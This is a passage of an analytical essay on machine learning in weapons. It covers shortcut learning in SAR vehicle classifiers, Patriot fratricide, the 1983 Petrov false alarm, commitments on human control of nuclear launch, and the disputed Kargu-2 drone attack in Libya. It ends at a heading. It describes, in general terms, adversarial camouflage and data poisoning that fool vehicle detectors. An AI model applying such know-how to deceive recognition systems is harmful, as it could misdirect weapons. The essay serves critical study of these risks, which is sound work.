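A learned classifier gets its criteria differently. Developers show it many labelled examples, and it adjusts internal numbers, called weights, until its labels mostly match theirs. Nobody tells it which features to use. Suppose a very simple one has to distinguish tanks from tractors. All the tanks in its training pictures stand on sand and all the tractors on grass, and some of the tanks' barrels are hidden. Sand is then a more dependable clue than a barrel, so training might produce this formula:

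score = 1 × (barrel visible) + 3 × (sandy ground) − 2

probability of a tank = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

Each item in brackets counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is not.

| Picture | In the training data? | Score | Probability of a tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank on sand, barrel visible | Yes | 2 | 88 percent |
| Tank on sand, barrel hidden | Yes | 1 | 73 percent |
| Tractor on grass | Yes | −2 | 12 percent |
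| Tractor on sand | No | 1 | 73 percent |
| Tank on grass, barrel visible | No | −1 | 27 percent |

The classifier labels every training picture correctly but gets both new pictures wrong. The mistake is easy to find because the classifier has only two weights. A real image classifier has millions, and usually no single weight stands for "sand".

Shaya (2026) found a real case of this in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* SAR (synthetic aperture radar) builds a picture of the ground from radar echoes, and researchers have long tested recognition software on MSTAR, a public set of SAR images of ten military vehicles. A modern network identified 99 percent of the vehicles correctly. Shaya then blanked out the centre of every image, which removed the vehicle, and trained and tested the network again. With only the surrounding ground to go on, it still identified 73 percent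 correctly, compared with the 10 percent expected from guessing.

That experiment does not show how much the original network relied on the background, because Shaya had retrained it on the blanked images. Shaya got better evidence by training a network on vehicles standing on sandstone and bare soil, then testing it on the same types of vehicle in cities, factories and woodland. Accuracy fell from 97 percent to 23 percent. With everything but the vehicle removed, accuracy was 31 percent, so the background had been causing some of the errors.

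### Where the analogy holds

Time pressure comes mainly from the speed of the threat. A crew facing a missile has a minute or less to respond, whether engineers wrote the classifier's criteria or the classifier learned them.

The problem of excessive trust also applies to machine learning, and better software may make it worse. *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College article, warns that people often accept the output of generally reliable models. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, adds that the AI models now entering military use give articulate recommendations with precise coordinates and ranked targets, which could encourage automation bias.

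A human check can depend on the software it is meant to correct, as one later change to Patriot shows. Brookings reports that the Army's manual now requires manual mode against aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles, but that crews typically engage anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. Patriot had mistaken the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, so this rule would not have protected it. A learned system would have the same weakness if its classification of a target determined whether a person had to approve the attack.

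The concern about complexity also applies to machine learning, but complexity explains less of the 2003 record than one might expect. The Tornado shootdown depended heavily on one set of broad criteria and a silent IFF system. The F/A-18 case is a better example because, in Hawley's account, radar interference and several connected batteries contributed to it. UNIDIR warned in 2016 that a learned system is often a single large network that is opaque once trained. In such a system, hidden interactions could occur inside the classifier as well as between the classifier and the rest of the weapon.

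Tests had revealed Patriot's misclassifications, but the Army never tested whether crews could catch them. Armed forces could easily repeat that omission with AI. According to War on the Rocks, a mandate to deploy models within 30 days is leaving the Pentagon less time to evaluate them. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon also raised the number of AI companies approved for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without expanding its evaluation staff or infrastructure to match.

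### Faults that investigators can trace

The British inquiry could trace the Tornado's misclassification to Patriot's broad missile criteria. The RAF commander who reviewed its findings recommended a specific repair to the Tornado, a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The timing error behind the 1991 Dhahran missile strike was equally specific, and programmers had already written a correction.

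Developers can seldom fix a learned system by correcting an identifiable line of code. UNIDIR wrote that even the operators of a trained network did not fully understand what it had learned, and that no one could formally prove how it would behave. Developers usually respond to a fault by retraining the system with more examples. They then have to repeat old tests, because the new weights may change results that were correct before.

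The contrast has exceptions. Experts still disagree about what Patriot's radar was tracking before the F/A-18 shootdown, even though the system was rule-based. Shaya identified a fault in a learned system without interpreting any weights, by hiding part of each image and seeing what changed. Investigators could run similar experiments after an accident if the weapon had saved its sensor data and the exact version of its software.

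A written rule can also be understandable and still dangerous. People with access to Patriot's criteria could inspect them for years before the war. This helped the inquiry explain why Patriot shot down the Tornado, but it did not prevent the crew's deaths.

### Unfamiliar data, gaps and deception

A rule uses only the features its designers chose, so a change in the background will not affect a rule based on speed. A learned classifier may use anything that separated the examples in its training data, so a change that looks irrelevant to a person can ruin its performance.

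How much accuracy falls depends greatly on what changes between training and testing. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced the larger set of SAR images that Shaya used to test changes of scene. It covers 40 types of civilian vehicle. The network that did best in familiar conditions identified 96 percent of the vehicles correctly. Its accuracy was still 89 percent when it was trained on one radar frequency band and tested on another, but only 20 percent when it was trained on simple scenes and tested on cluttered ones. A different network did best in the cluttered scenes, with 34 percent. A good result after one kind of change therefore gives little assurance about another.

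Viewing angle also affects accuracy. Shaya trained networks on images from certain downward angles and tested them at others, keeping the amount of training data constant. Average accuracy was 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45. Training at more angles did not help when it left fewer images for each.

Gaps in the data also made the network favor vehicles it had already seen from the test angle. In one experiment, it had seen 30 vehicle types from that angle but ten others only from an angle 45 degrees away. It correctly named just 9 percent of the images of those ten and labeled about 90 percent as one of the 30. When it had seen no vehicles from the test angle, it named 22 percent correctly. The network that had seen the 30 had apparently learned that any image from that angle must show one of them.

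In war, such a gap could lead a network to label an allied vehicle missing from its training data as an enemy vehicle it was trained on. The experiment does not show how often this would happen, because the network had to choose one of 40 labels, none of which was "unknown". Shaya describes the wrong answers as confident but reports no confidence scores. A weapon could also have a safeguard that the experiment lacked. Because the radar's angle is always known, Shaya suggests a hand-written rule that would send an image to an analyst whenever the nearest training example of a possible vehicle comes from a very different angle.

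Maven provides at least one military example from outside the laboratory. According to ARI, its image-recognition component was at first trained only on data from the Middle East and Afghanistan. When the United States tried to use it to monitor refugee movements after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it was not useful until developers added satellite images of Ukraine. ARI describes this as software working as designed on inputs it was not designed for. The same description fits Patriot in skies full of friendly aircraft, but Patriot's designers could have listed in advance which flight profiles would meet its criteria.

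Enemies can deliberately exploit these weaknesses. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing (2026)* describes patterns that make software fail to detect vehicles. Patterns made using two detectors also worked against others, cutting a standard detection score by at least 47 percent. The patterns also reduced the software's confidence in a physical test, where they were projected and photographed.

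Opponents could try to fool a rule-based system such as Patriot, for example by flying like a friendly aircraft, but they would have to change something its rules measured. A learned system may respond to details that a person would ignore. ARI cites a demonstration in which pieces of tape on a stop sign made software read it as a speed limit sign. An enemy might also tamper with the training data, which is known as data poisoning. The closest equivalent for Patriot would be false intelligence about enemy missiles, but an engineer could see how it had changed the written criteria.

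Most of the camouflage results concern missed vehicles, which would usually make a weapon less effective rather than more dangerous to bystanders. These results support the claim that enemies can fool learned systems, but they don't by themselves show that enemies could make a weapon attack the wrong target. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition (2025)*, a survey of the field, lists stable performance under jamming and adversarial interference as one requirement for a recognition system.

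### The pessimistic and optimistic inferences

The pessimistic inference is that weapons that use machine learning will fail as Patriot did, and in new ways too. Their operators will still be short of time and inclined to trust what the screen shows, and the classifier may also rely on irrelevant details without anyone having noticed. Ding supports a moderate version of this view in *Machine Failing*. He accepts that AI will bring new risks but thinks past military software should be the foundation for understanding them.

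The optimistic inference is that Patriot failed because its classification was crude, and that modern AI can do better. A learned classifier can combine many weak clues that engineers would struggle to write down. Liu and colleagues achieved 96 percent accuracy across 40 similar vehicle types, which is evidence of this ability, though they did not compare their classifier with a hand-written one.

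There is also evidence that developers can repair learned systems. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained software on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. Its score for correctly naming and locating vehicles, out of 100, fell from 87 on uncamouflaged vehicles to 57 on camouflaged ones. Adding camouflage to the training photographs with an AI image editor raised the score on real camouflaged vehicles to 70. Drawing black bars across the photographs instead raised it to 63.

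The repair worked unevenly. The score rose from 54 to 74 on vehicles covered in foliage. It fell from 75 to 71 on multi-spectral camouflage, a specialised military type that the image editor reproduced poorly, although results varied enough between runs that this drop may be due to chance. Adapting the editor with 14 pairs of example images then raised the score to between 76 and 80, depending on the share of artificial images. The researchers could make these improvements because they knew which kinds of camouflage to expect. The test also used only 303 photographs of camouflaged vehicles, mostly taken from close up.

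The two inferences can both be true, because a learned classifier could make fewer mistakes than Patriot in familiar conditions and still fail more unexpectedly in new ones. None of these studies compares learned and rule-based software on the same military task, so they do not show which would make more mistakes overall.

Replacing Patriot's rules with machine learning would not in itself have saved the Tornado, because the result would have depended on the training data. If developers had trained a classifier on radar tracks in which friendly jets almost always answered IFF queries, silence would have been an excellent sign of a hostile object. The classifier might have relied on it heavily enough to misidentify the Tornado. Patriot's engineers had deliberately included the same clue in the rules. If the data had contained many descending jets with broken IFF, the classifier might have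 learned to tell them from missiles by small differences in speed and trajectory. Patriot's mistaken "firings" on friendly aircraft in exercises could have supplied some of those examples.

Software can also combine machine learning with hand-written rules and fail-safes, as UNIDIR noted self-driving cars did. A learned classifier could label objects, while a written rule overrode the label "missile" for anything flying at the speed of a jet. This would make the software somewhat easier to understand, as Patriot's rules were, but designers would again have to decide where to set the speed threshold.

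### The argument of "Algorithmic Fratricide"

The analyst Branko Ruzic extends the Tornado case to networked AI in a December 2025 article for Small Wars Journal. He argues that an error hidden in training data could spread across sensor networks before anyone can stop it. Some steps in his argument are well supported, but others are forecasts.

| Step in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| Faults in identification, procedures and equipment led to the Tornado shootdown | Evidenced by the British inquiry |
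| Gaps in training data can make AI mislabel vehicles | Evidenced by Shaya's experiments, which appeared later |
| AI labels an allied T-72 tank hostile with 89 percent confidence | Invented example |
| The US and UK are developing networks that combine data from many sensors | Evidenced by contracts and prototypes |
| These networks will carry hidden errors into combat unless armed forces test for them rigorously | Projected |
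| AI recommends an attack on an allied convoy, which another unit stops just in time | Invented scenario |
| The same error would appear at every point that uses the same model | Plausible, but overstated |
| A mistaken attack would halt joint operations and damage the alliance | Projected |

One realistic part of the T-72 example is that the type of tank does not show whose side it is on, since several countries use Soviet-designed tanks. Even a perfect vehicle classifier would need other information, such as the tank's location or a friendly tracking signal. Ruzic also says coalition forces found in 2003 that their targeting systems struggled with non-NATO and captured equipment. He gives no source, and the Patriot shootdowns do not support the claim, since the Tornado and the F/A-18 were both standard NATO aircraft.

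His account of current programmes is more specific. In March 2024 the US Army gave the software company Palantir a $178.4 million contract for ten prototype TITAN vehicles, which combine data from many sensors to help find targets. Britain is spending £19.7 million on Nexus, which is meant to give allied air forces a shared picture. These facts show that a faulty label could spread further than it did in 2003, but not that either system produces faulty labels. Ruzic's heading for the imagined convoy story, "A Scenario Already in Motion", makes it sound more like a documented event.

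Hand-written rules could already cause the same failure in several systems at once. In 2003, the Tornado met criteria in Patriot's software, and eleven days later two batteries mistook the F/A-18 for a missile. Ruzic, however, contrasts the failure of "a single battery's identification system" that year with an AI error that would appear everywhere at once. Machine learning could make shared failures harder to notice in advance, and the camouflage study suggests that even different detectors can have the same weakness.

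Identical models may make different mistakes if their inputs differ. Shaya's results on viewing angle suggest that two sensors observing the same vehicle from different directions could label it differently. The greater danger in a network may be that everyone else receives one sensor's wrong label and treats it as established. Something similar happened without machine learning on the Vincennes, when the crew heard "F-14" over the internal circuit.

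The predicted political damage has little support in the Patriot record. Ruzic says the Tornado loss caused months of friction within the coalition, but cites no source. The invasion continued, and the restriction that followed the second shootdown applied to Patriot units, not to joint operations as a whole. A larger or more obviously preventable attack on allies might have worse effects, but the 2003 cases cannot show that it would.

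Ruzic's proposals depend less on his scenario than his warnings do. He wants independent teams to try to make each system fail, using allied vehicles and deliberate deception, and he wants those teams to have the power to block its use. He also wants records of where training data came from, logs of the system's inputs, and commanders with clear authority to switch it off. Shaya's experiments support testing with missing vehicles and new surroundings. Logs would make up for some of the traceability that learned systems lack.

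He is less convincing when he suggests that displays should show a confidence score with a margin of error, such as 92 percent plus or minus 15. Developers can check such figures only against examples they have, and a margin accurate for those may be far too small for a vehicle or landscape the system has never encountered. The Patriot case better supports giving testers the power to block a system. Exercises had exposed Patriot's problems before the war, but no tester could hold it back from combat until the Army fixed them.

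## The 1983 false alarm and human judgment in nuclear decisions

Supporters of human control often cite a decision made on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. One good decision cannot establish how well people judge in general, just as a few shootdowns cannot establish how often machines err.

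### The night of the alarm

Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a bunker outside Moscow that received data from Oko, a satellite system designed to detect missiles launched from US bases. The Soviet Union's existing early-warning radars could detect warheads only after they rose above the horizon. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), the radars gave leaders perhaps 15 minutes to respond, and the satellites might extend this to 30. Oko had formally entered service only nine months earlier. Relations with the United States were very tense, and three weeks before the alarm Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people.

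Just after midnight a siren sounded and a screen showed the word "launch". About a minute later the system reported a second missile, then three more, and the message changed to "missile strike". The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. The crew found no fault in the equipment or software, but a visual check showed no missiles. Petrov called headquarters and reported a malfunction. He told the BBC (*Stanislav Petrov*, 2013) that he knew he was right only 23 minutes later, when nothing had happened.

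Over the years Petrov gave several reasons for his doubts. The best known is that he expected the United States to start a nuclear war with a massive attack, not five missiles. He also knew that Oko was new and that false alarms happened. He told the BBC that the warning seemed suspiciously clear, because a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks and he was not sure that was possible in the circumstances. He put the odds of a real attack at about even.

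Some accounts add that Soviet ground radars detected nothing. Scharre writes in *Army of None* that Petrov called the radar operators for confirmation before he decided. Based on figures from Forden and colleagues, the radars could not have detected a real attack for roughly its first 15 minutes, so an early report that they had detected nothing would have told him little. Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) describes a check of the picture from the satellites' own sensors, which could have shown a launch much sooner.

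Petrov said nothing publicly for ten years, and almost no Soviet documents about such incidents are available. Accounts of what he thought and felt that night therefore rely on his later interviews. Other evidence indicates that the alarm happened and that the military took it seriously, including a 1993 article in a Russian military history journal, which Podvig cites for the findings of a high-level commission.

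### Why the satellites saw missiles

Forden and colleagues reconstructed the positions of the satellite, the missile fields and the sun. The satellite watching the United States, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit, almost 32,000 kilometres up. When the alarm began, Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana lay on a straight line between the satellite and the sun. High clouds over the base could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors, which were meant to detect hot exhaust gases.

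Soviet designers had tried to prevent this kind of error by having the satellite view the missile fields from a very shallow angle, so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the unwanted light. But sunlight reflecting off high clouds passes through much less air, and near the equinox the angles happened to line up.

The three researchers called this explanation a guess, but later evidence supports it. In 1984 the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite in a different orbit as a backup, which made it very unlikely that reflections would blind both at once. Petrov told TIME that a six-month investigation had also traced the alarm to sunlight on clouds. Podvig reports that the commission blamed software that had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting.

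### What Petrov could decide

Petrov's job was to assess warnings and report them to his superiors. He could tell them that an attack was under way, but not how to respond, and he was several levels below anyone who could launch missiles. Scharre blurs this in *Army of None* when he writes of what would follow if Petrov "told Soviet command to fire nuclear missiles".

It is unclear whether Petrov could have kept the alarm from his superiors. The BBC says he decided not to report the launches. Podvig thinks the computer's alarm went up the chain of command automatically, through the headquarters of the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces to the General Staff, and that Petrov's assessment followed. Forden and colleagues note that Petrov remembered headquarters calling him for more information, which fits Podvig's version. If Podvig is right, Petrov's contribution was to tell people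 who already had the warning not to believe it.

Podvig also describes what should have happened if they had believed it. The General Staff would have set up a conference call with the political and military leaders, who could issue a "preliminary command". This command connected the system without launching any missiles, and was needed because in peacetime the forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation of the attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before the leaders decided whether to retaliate.

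Soviet planners considered launching on warning alone in the late 1960s but rejected it because they expected enough missiles to survive an attack and their radars could not give them enough time. By 1983 they were preparing to retaliate during an attack, but only after the first explosions.

This account is more persuasive than the BBC's statement that a retaliatory strike "would have been almost certain", because it explains each step and why the Soviet Union had adopted it. Podvig finds no evidence that the General Staff considered acting on the alarm and thinks someone would probably have recognised it as false without Petrov. But the account depends heavily on memoirs and interviews, and it describes a procedure that frightened leaders might not have followed. Scharre is more careful on this point in his earlier paper than in his book, writing that what would have happened if Petrov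 had reported an attack "can only be surmised".

### The case for keeping people in warning and launch

Scharre uses the episode to argue that people should act as a fail-safe, and the argument has five steps:

1. A computer reported an attack that was not happening.
2. It was working as built, and the facts that exposed its error were outside its data.
3. A person used knowledge of the wider situation to reject the report.
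4. A machine in that person's place would have done whatever its program told it to do.
5. People should therefore remain part of nuclear warning and launch decisions.

Scharre adds that such errors are harder to correct between enemies. Soviet leaders had a hotline to Washington, but they could not have relied on an American denial, because the United States would also have denied a real attack.

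Campaigners have also adopted Petrov as a symbol. The Future of Life Institute, which supports a treaty on autonomous weapons, gave him a posthumous award in 2018. Arms control groups call more broadly for human control, as in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

The claim that the machine worked as built is only partly true. The broadcaster RFE/RL reports that a program failed to filter out reflections from clouds, as it was supposed to. The software may have followed its code exactly, but it did not do what its designers wanted. Some of the evidence against the alarm also came from the satellites, because the visual check used their picture. The facts outside the system's data were how the United States would probably begin a war and how little anyone should trust a system that had been in service for nine months.

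### How often people get it right

The known cases are biased toward those in which people rejected a false alarm, because if someone had accepted one and started a nuclear war, few people might have survived to cite it.

A less famous Soviet incident is better evidence of how often people catch such errors. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about 30 command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces. Podvig writes that only one centre obeyed, and that the others recognised the order as a mistake. The error rate was therefore about 3 percent, although by the method applied earlier to Patriot, the true rate could be from 0.1 to 17 percent. The centres may also have talked to one another. The order was to raise readiness, so it may have been easier or harder to doubt than a warning of incoming missiles.

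Even a 3 percent error rate would be worrying if the decision depended on one officer. Suppose three officers in a chain each have a 1 in 30 chance of accepting a false alarm. If they judge independently, all three will accept about one false alarm in 27,000. If the two senior officers just believe the first, the rate is still 1 in 30. Additional officers reduce the risk only to the extent that they have other information or are willing to disagree.

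Petrov told the BBC that another officer would have raised the alarm. He said that he was the only one in his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues had learned to give and obey orders. Podvig's evidence that operators generally knew the system was unreliable counts against this opinion. If Petrov was right, though, the episode is a weak argument for human control, because safety depended on who was on duty.

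Petrov's treatment afterwards would not have encouraged others to copy him. According to RFE/RL, his superiors first praised him and promised a reward, then reprimanded him over paperwork. He believed the investigators wanted a scapegoat for a system that had gone into service too early.

Relying on context can also go badly wrong. Officers on the Vincennes expected an attack and overrode correct data showing that an airliner was climbing. Petrov also trusted his expectations over his instruments, but his expectations happened to be right. Anyone who recommends trusting human judgment over a machine's report needs a way to tell these situations apart before the outcome is known.

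### Could software have rejected the alarm?

Petrov's best-known reason would be easy to program. According to Podvig, the Soviet system already distinguished between a single target, a group of targets and a massive launch. Engineers could have added a rule that marked any small group as a probable false alarm until another sensor confirmed the launch.

Software could also weigh the evidence numerically. As an invented example, suppose that the chance of an American attack on any one night is 1 in 100,000, and that 1 in 100 such attacks would begin with about five missiles. Suppose also that the satellites falsely report about five missiles on 1 night in 1,000. The odds that a five-missile warning is false are then

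(1/1,000) ÷ (1/100,000 × 1/100) = 10,000 to 1.

If every real attack began with five missiles, the odds would be only 100 to 1. The number of missiles is therefore strong evidence, and a computer can use it as well as a person. Petrov was much less confident, putting the odds at 50-50.

Nobody knew the numbers, because the Soviet Union had only nine months of experience with Oko in service and none with American nuclear attacks. An enemy could also have exploited the rule, since a few missiles aimed at Soviet leaders and command centres might have been a sensible way to begin a war. Soviet planners worried enough about such an attack to build backup command posts. Petrov's reasoning had the same weakness, but an enemy could not have counted on every duty officer reasoning as he did.

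A stronger reply from defenders of human judgment is that designers cannot list every reason for doubt in advance. Other false alarms had quite different causes. In January 1978 a Soviet commander, showing a radar site to a visiting official, ran the computer in training mode without telling headquarters. The General Staff received a warning of a missile attack from China, and the early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979 the system treated an American missile path used for calibration as real. In January 1995 a Norwegian research rocket set off a Russian alarm, probably because Norway's advance notice had not reached the radar operators. The United States also had false warnings in 1979 and 1980, and *Nuclear weapons, AI and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs some of them from declassified documents.

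A rule about small attacks would not necessarily have stopped any of these false alarms. Someone who could telephone the radar site might have discovered the 1978 mistake, whatever the screen showed, although a person also caused that alarm. These cases support having people who can look for explanations that no programmer foresaw. They don't support leaving those people without automatic checks, since the backup satellite would probably have prevented the 1983 alarm without any human judgment.

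### When one mistake costs too much

The other argument against automation is that a single error could do practically unlimited harm. An air-defence system that makes half as many mistakes as its predecessor is an improvement, but a nuclear launch system might never operate again after its first mistake, so its average performance matters less than its chance of ever failing. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance of accidental war each year adds up to a chance of almost 5 percent over 50 years.

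This alone is not an argument for keeping people in the decision, since a mistaken human launch would be just as terrible. The reason to keep them is that they can check the machine's warnings. If a launch requires both a machine's warning and a person's agreement, adding the person cannot increase the number of launches caused by false warnings, and it will reduce them whenever the person correctly refuses. The risk is that the person might reject a real warning. The Soviet Union could accept that risk because it expected to be able to retaliate after an attack.

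The argument is weaker if a government believes that it must launch within minutes or lose its missiles. Waiting by mistake then seems almost as dangerous as firing by mistake, and officials are more likely to see a doubtful officer as a liability. The argument is also weaker if the person has no information except what the machine provides, because automation bias could then make their agreement a formality.

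The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which could send launch orders to missile silos if an attack had destroyed the normal chain of command. In the 1980s, officials discussed a mode, often called the Dead Hand, in which a reserve command post would issue the order automatically once certain conditions were met, including nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership. According to Podvig, the idea did not win enough support and the system never operated that way, so a person would still have had to assess the situation.

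Podvig's account suggests a broader lesson than the popular story does. Petrov's judgment was one safeguard among several, and the most important may have been that no alarm required an immediate launch, which gave everyone in the chain time to find out that the 1983 alarm was false.

### Whether the lesson applies to conventional weapons

Scharre cites Petrov in a paper about autonomous weapons generally, but decisions about conventional weapons are far more numerous than decisions about nuclear launch, and each mistake usually does much less harm. Armed forces might therefore reasonably accept a conventional system that makes occasional strange mistakes if it kills fewer people overall, but nobody could responsibly make the same trade with nuclear launch.

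The consequences of waiting also differ between these cases. If Petrov called a real attack false, other people and sensors could still correct him. The Patriot crew had about a minute to respond to what appeared to be a missile coming towards it, and if the missile had been real, waiting could have killed them. Petrov also had a strong reason to think an attack was unlikely that night, which a ship's crew under missile attack in wartime does not have.

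The Petrov case is a better comparison for conventional weapons whose mistakes could spread, either through a fault shared by thousands of drones or through an unintended attack that starts a war with a nuclear-armed country. Requiring confirmation and delaying anything irreversible, as the Soviets did, would be sensible in such cases. For an ordinary engagement, the Petrov case supports giving operators independent information and permission to doubt the machine, but it can't show that a person must approve every shot.

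### Commitments on human control of nuclear launch

Several nuclear powers now say that people will remain in control, but their promises differ. On 16 November 2024 the United States and China affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and Britain promise human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", which is similar to the wording of the United States' 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. The UN General Assembly's resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), quotes the American-Chinese and French-British statements and urges other countries to make similar ones.

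Software could replace an officer in Petrov's position without breaking the American-Chinese promise, as long as a leader still decided whether to launch. The French and British wording seems to cover the officer's role too, because a missile warning informs the leader's decision.

In the US Congress, Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill in 2023 to prohibit spending federal money on the launch of nuclear weapons by an autonomous system without meaningful human control. The bill did not become law. Congress instead put a milder statement of policy into the defence authorisation act for 2025. The statement says that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action.

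| Commitment | What it covers | Would it keep a person in Petrov's job? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China affirmation, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No | None; a political statement |
| French and British policy | Actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions | Probably | None; each government's own policy |
| US defence act for 2025 | Nuclear safeguards, including human action to carry out a president's decision | Unclear | A statement of policy without a ban |
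| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Probably, if early warning counts as part of these systems | None; a recommendation to states |

Resolution 80/23 goes furthest, demanding human control and oversight of these systems until countries have eliminated nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear powers to publish policies stating that AI will not initiate decisions on nuclear use by itself. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, every nuclear-weapon state opposed it or abstained. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* also describes a divide between nuclear and non-nuclear countries.

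The United States voted against the resolution despite having made a similar promise with China a year earlier. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes an American objection to "a global governance regime", but that objection was to a broader resolution on military AI. The vote does not withdraw the 2024 promise, but it does suggest that the United States is more willing to state a principle than to let the General Assembly define or monitor it.

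The General Assembly put the subject on its agenda again for the session that opened in September 2026. On 4 December 2026, WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reported that the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons had called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control.

None of the four commitments sets a minimum time for a decision or requires a second source of warning, although time and confirmation probably made the 1983 alarm less dangerous than is often believed. Russia's published doctrine has moved away from such safeguards. Since 2020 it has listed "reliable data" on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies as a possible reason for using nuclear weapons, and in 2024 Russia widened this to cover massive attacks by aircraft and other weapons. Podvig thinks the statement may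 be meant to make attackers uncertain, and that Russia's actual procedures may not have changed much. If they have, a Russian officer who doubts a warning today could have less time to convince anyone than Petrov did.

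## Kargu-2 and arguments built on unconfirmed incidents

Nobody has established whether a Kargu-2 drone in Libya chose its own target, whereas the 1983 false alarm certainly happened, even if much of the detail comes from Petrov. Campaigners, journalists and sceptics have still drawn conclusions from the Kargu-2 case since 2021, and some of those conclusions depend much more than others on whether the drone chose its target.

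### What the UN panel wrote

The Kargu-2 claim comes from two sentences in a 548-page UN report, *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). The Panel monitored UN sanctions, including an arms embargo, during a civil war between the Turkish-backed Government of National Accord and forces under the commander Khalifa Haftar. In spring 2020 the government's side pushed Haftar's troops away from Tripoli.

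The Panel wrote that "the unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops. Unmanned combat aerial vehicles are armed drones such as the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, which a pilot flies from the ground. The Panel's example of a lethal autonomous weapons system was the Kargu-2, a small four-rotor drone that dives at a target and explodes. It added that the autonomous systems were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the ...", and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability.

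That describes how the weapons were set up, but not what happened in any particular attack. An operator might have picked a target on a video feed and let the drone finish the attack without a radio link, which would make the attack semi-autonomous. The word "find" suggests that the drone searched for targets itself, since an ordinary fire-and-forget missile only follows a target that someone has already chosen. But the Panel did not explain how it knew this or say that operators had lost contact with their drones. The electronic jamming it described had disabled Haftar's drones, not the government's.

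The Panel also did not connect the Kargu-2 to a particular convoy, place or day. News stories usually date the attack to March 2020, but the Panel gave 27 March only as the start of the government's offensive. In its list of embargo violations, the Panel gave 27 May as the date the Kargu-2's transfer to Libya was identified, though the drones may have arrived earlier.

The Panel reported no deaths or injuries from the Kargu-2. The next paragraph of its report uses the phrase "significant casualties" in reference to Haftar's Pantsir S-1 air-defence systems. James Vincent of The Verge, in an otherwise careful article, took this to mean casualties among Haftar's forces.

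The two sentences are hard to trace to a source. A footnote to the whole section lists confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, two published analyses, the Panel's own work and social media commentary. Aviation Week's *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode* traced the claim to a single confidential source, but the footnote with that wording is attached to the sentence about jamming. The Panel travelled to Libya in late November 2020, nearly six months after Haftar's troops had left the Tripoli area.

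The Panel also had little reason to investigate how the drone had operated. It held Turkey responsible for sending the Kargu-2 to Libya, which broke the embargo even if a person controlled every flight.

### How a possible attack became a first killing

The report appeared in March 2021 but attracted wide attention only around the end of May. UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* credits Zachary Kallenborn and David Hambling with the first reports. Kallenborn's article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists was conditional. In a passage quoted by KPBS (2021), Kallenborn wrote that "if anyone was killed in an autonomous attack", it would probably be the first known case of an AI-based autonomous weapon killing someone. KPBS also noted that the Panel had not explicitly reported any deaths.

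Most outlets conveyed some of the doubt about the Kargu-2 incident. The New York Times did so in its headline, *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021). IntelliNews mentioned a killing in its headline, *Turkey ‘possibly behind world’s first battlefield killing by autonomous combat drone’*, but explained in the article that the UN Panel had not established whether anyone was killed or whether the drone was in autonomous or manual mode. Aviation Week presented the autonomous attack as a UN finding in its headline, but its first sentence said only that a drone "may have attacked". People who saw only the headlines would have come away much more certain than people who read the articles.

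Stop Killer Robots' *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* changed the Panel's wording further. It quoted the Panel as writing that the pursuit and attacks were carried out "by autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". This left out the words "the unmanned combat aerial vehicles or", which turned one of two possibilities into the only one. The campaign's version has some support in the next paragraph of the report, where the Panel wrote that both kinds of weapon had harassed the retreating troops. But the Panel seems to have classed the Kargu-2 as autonomous because of what it could do, whereas readers of the shortened quotation would probably assume that it had acted autonomously in these attacks.

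The case also appears in teaching material. In *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a case study on an ICRC website, Rešlová introduces it by writing that an autonomous weapon "might have been deployed in Libya, where it targeted fleeing fighters". Rešlová hedges the deployment but states the attack as fact. According to a note on the same page, the facts in such case studies may not always be proven.

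### The maker's denial and the analysts' doubts

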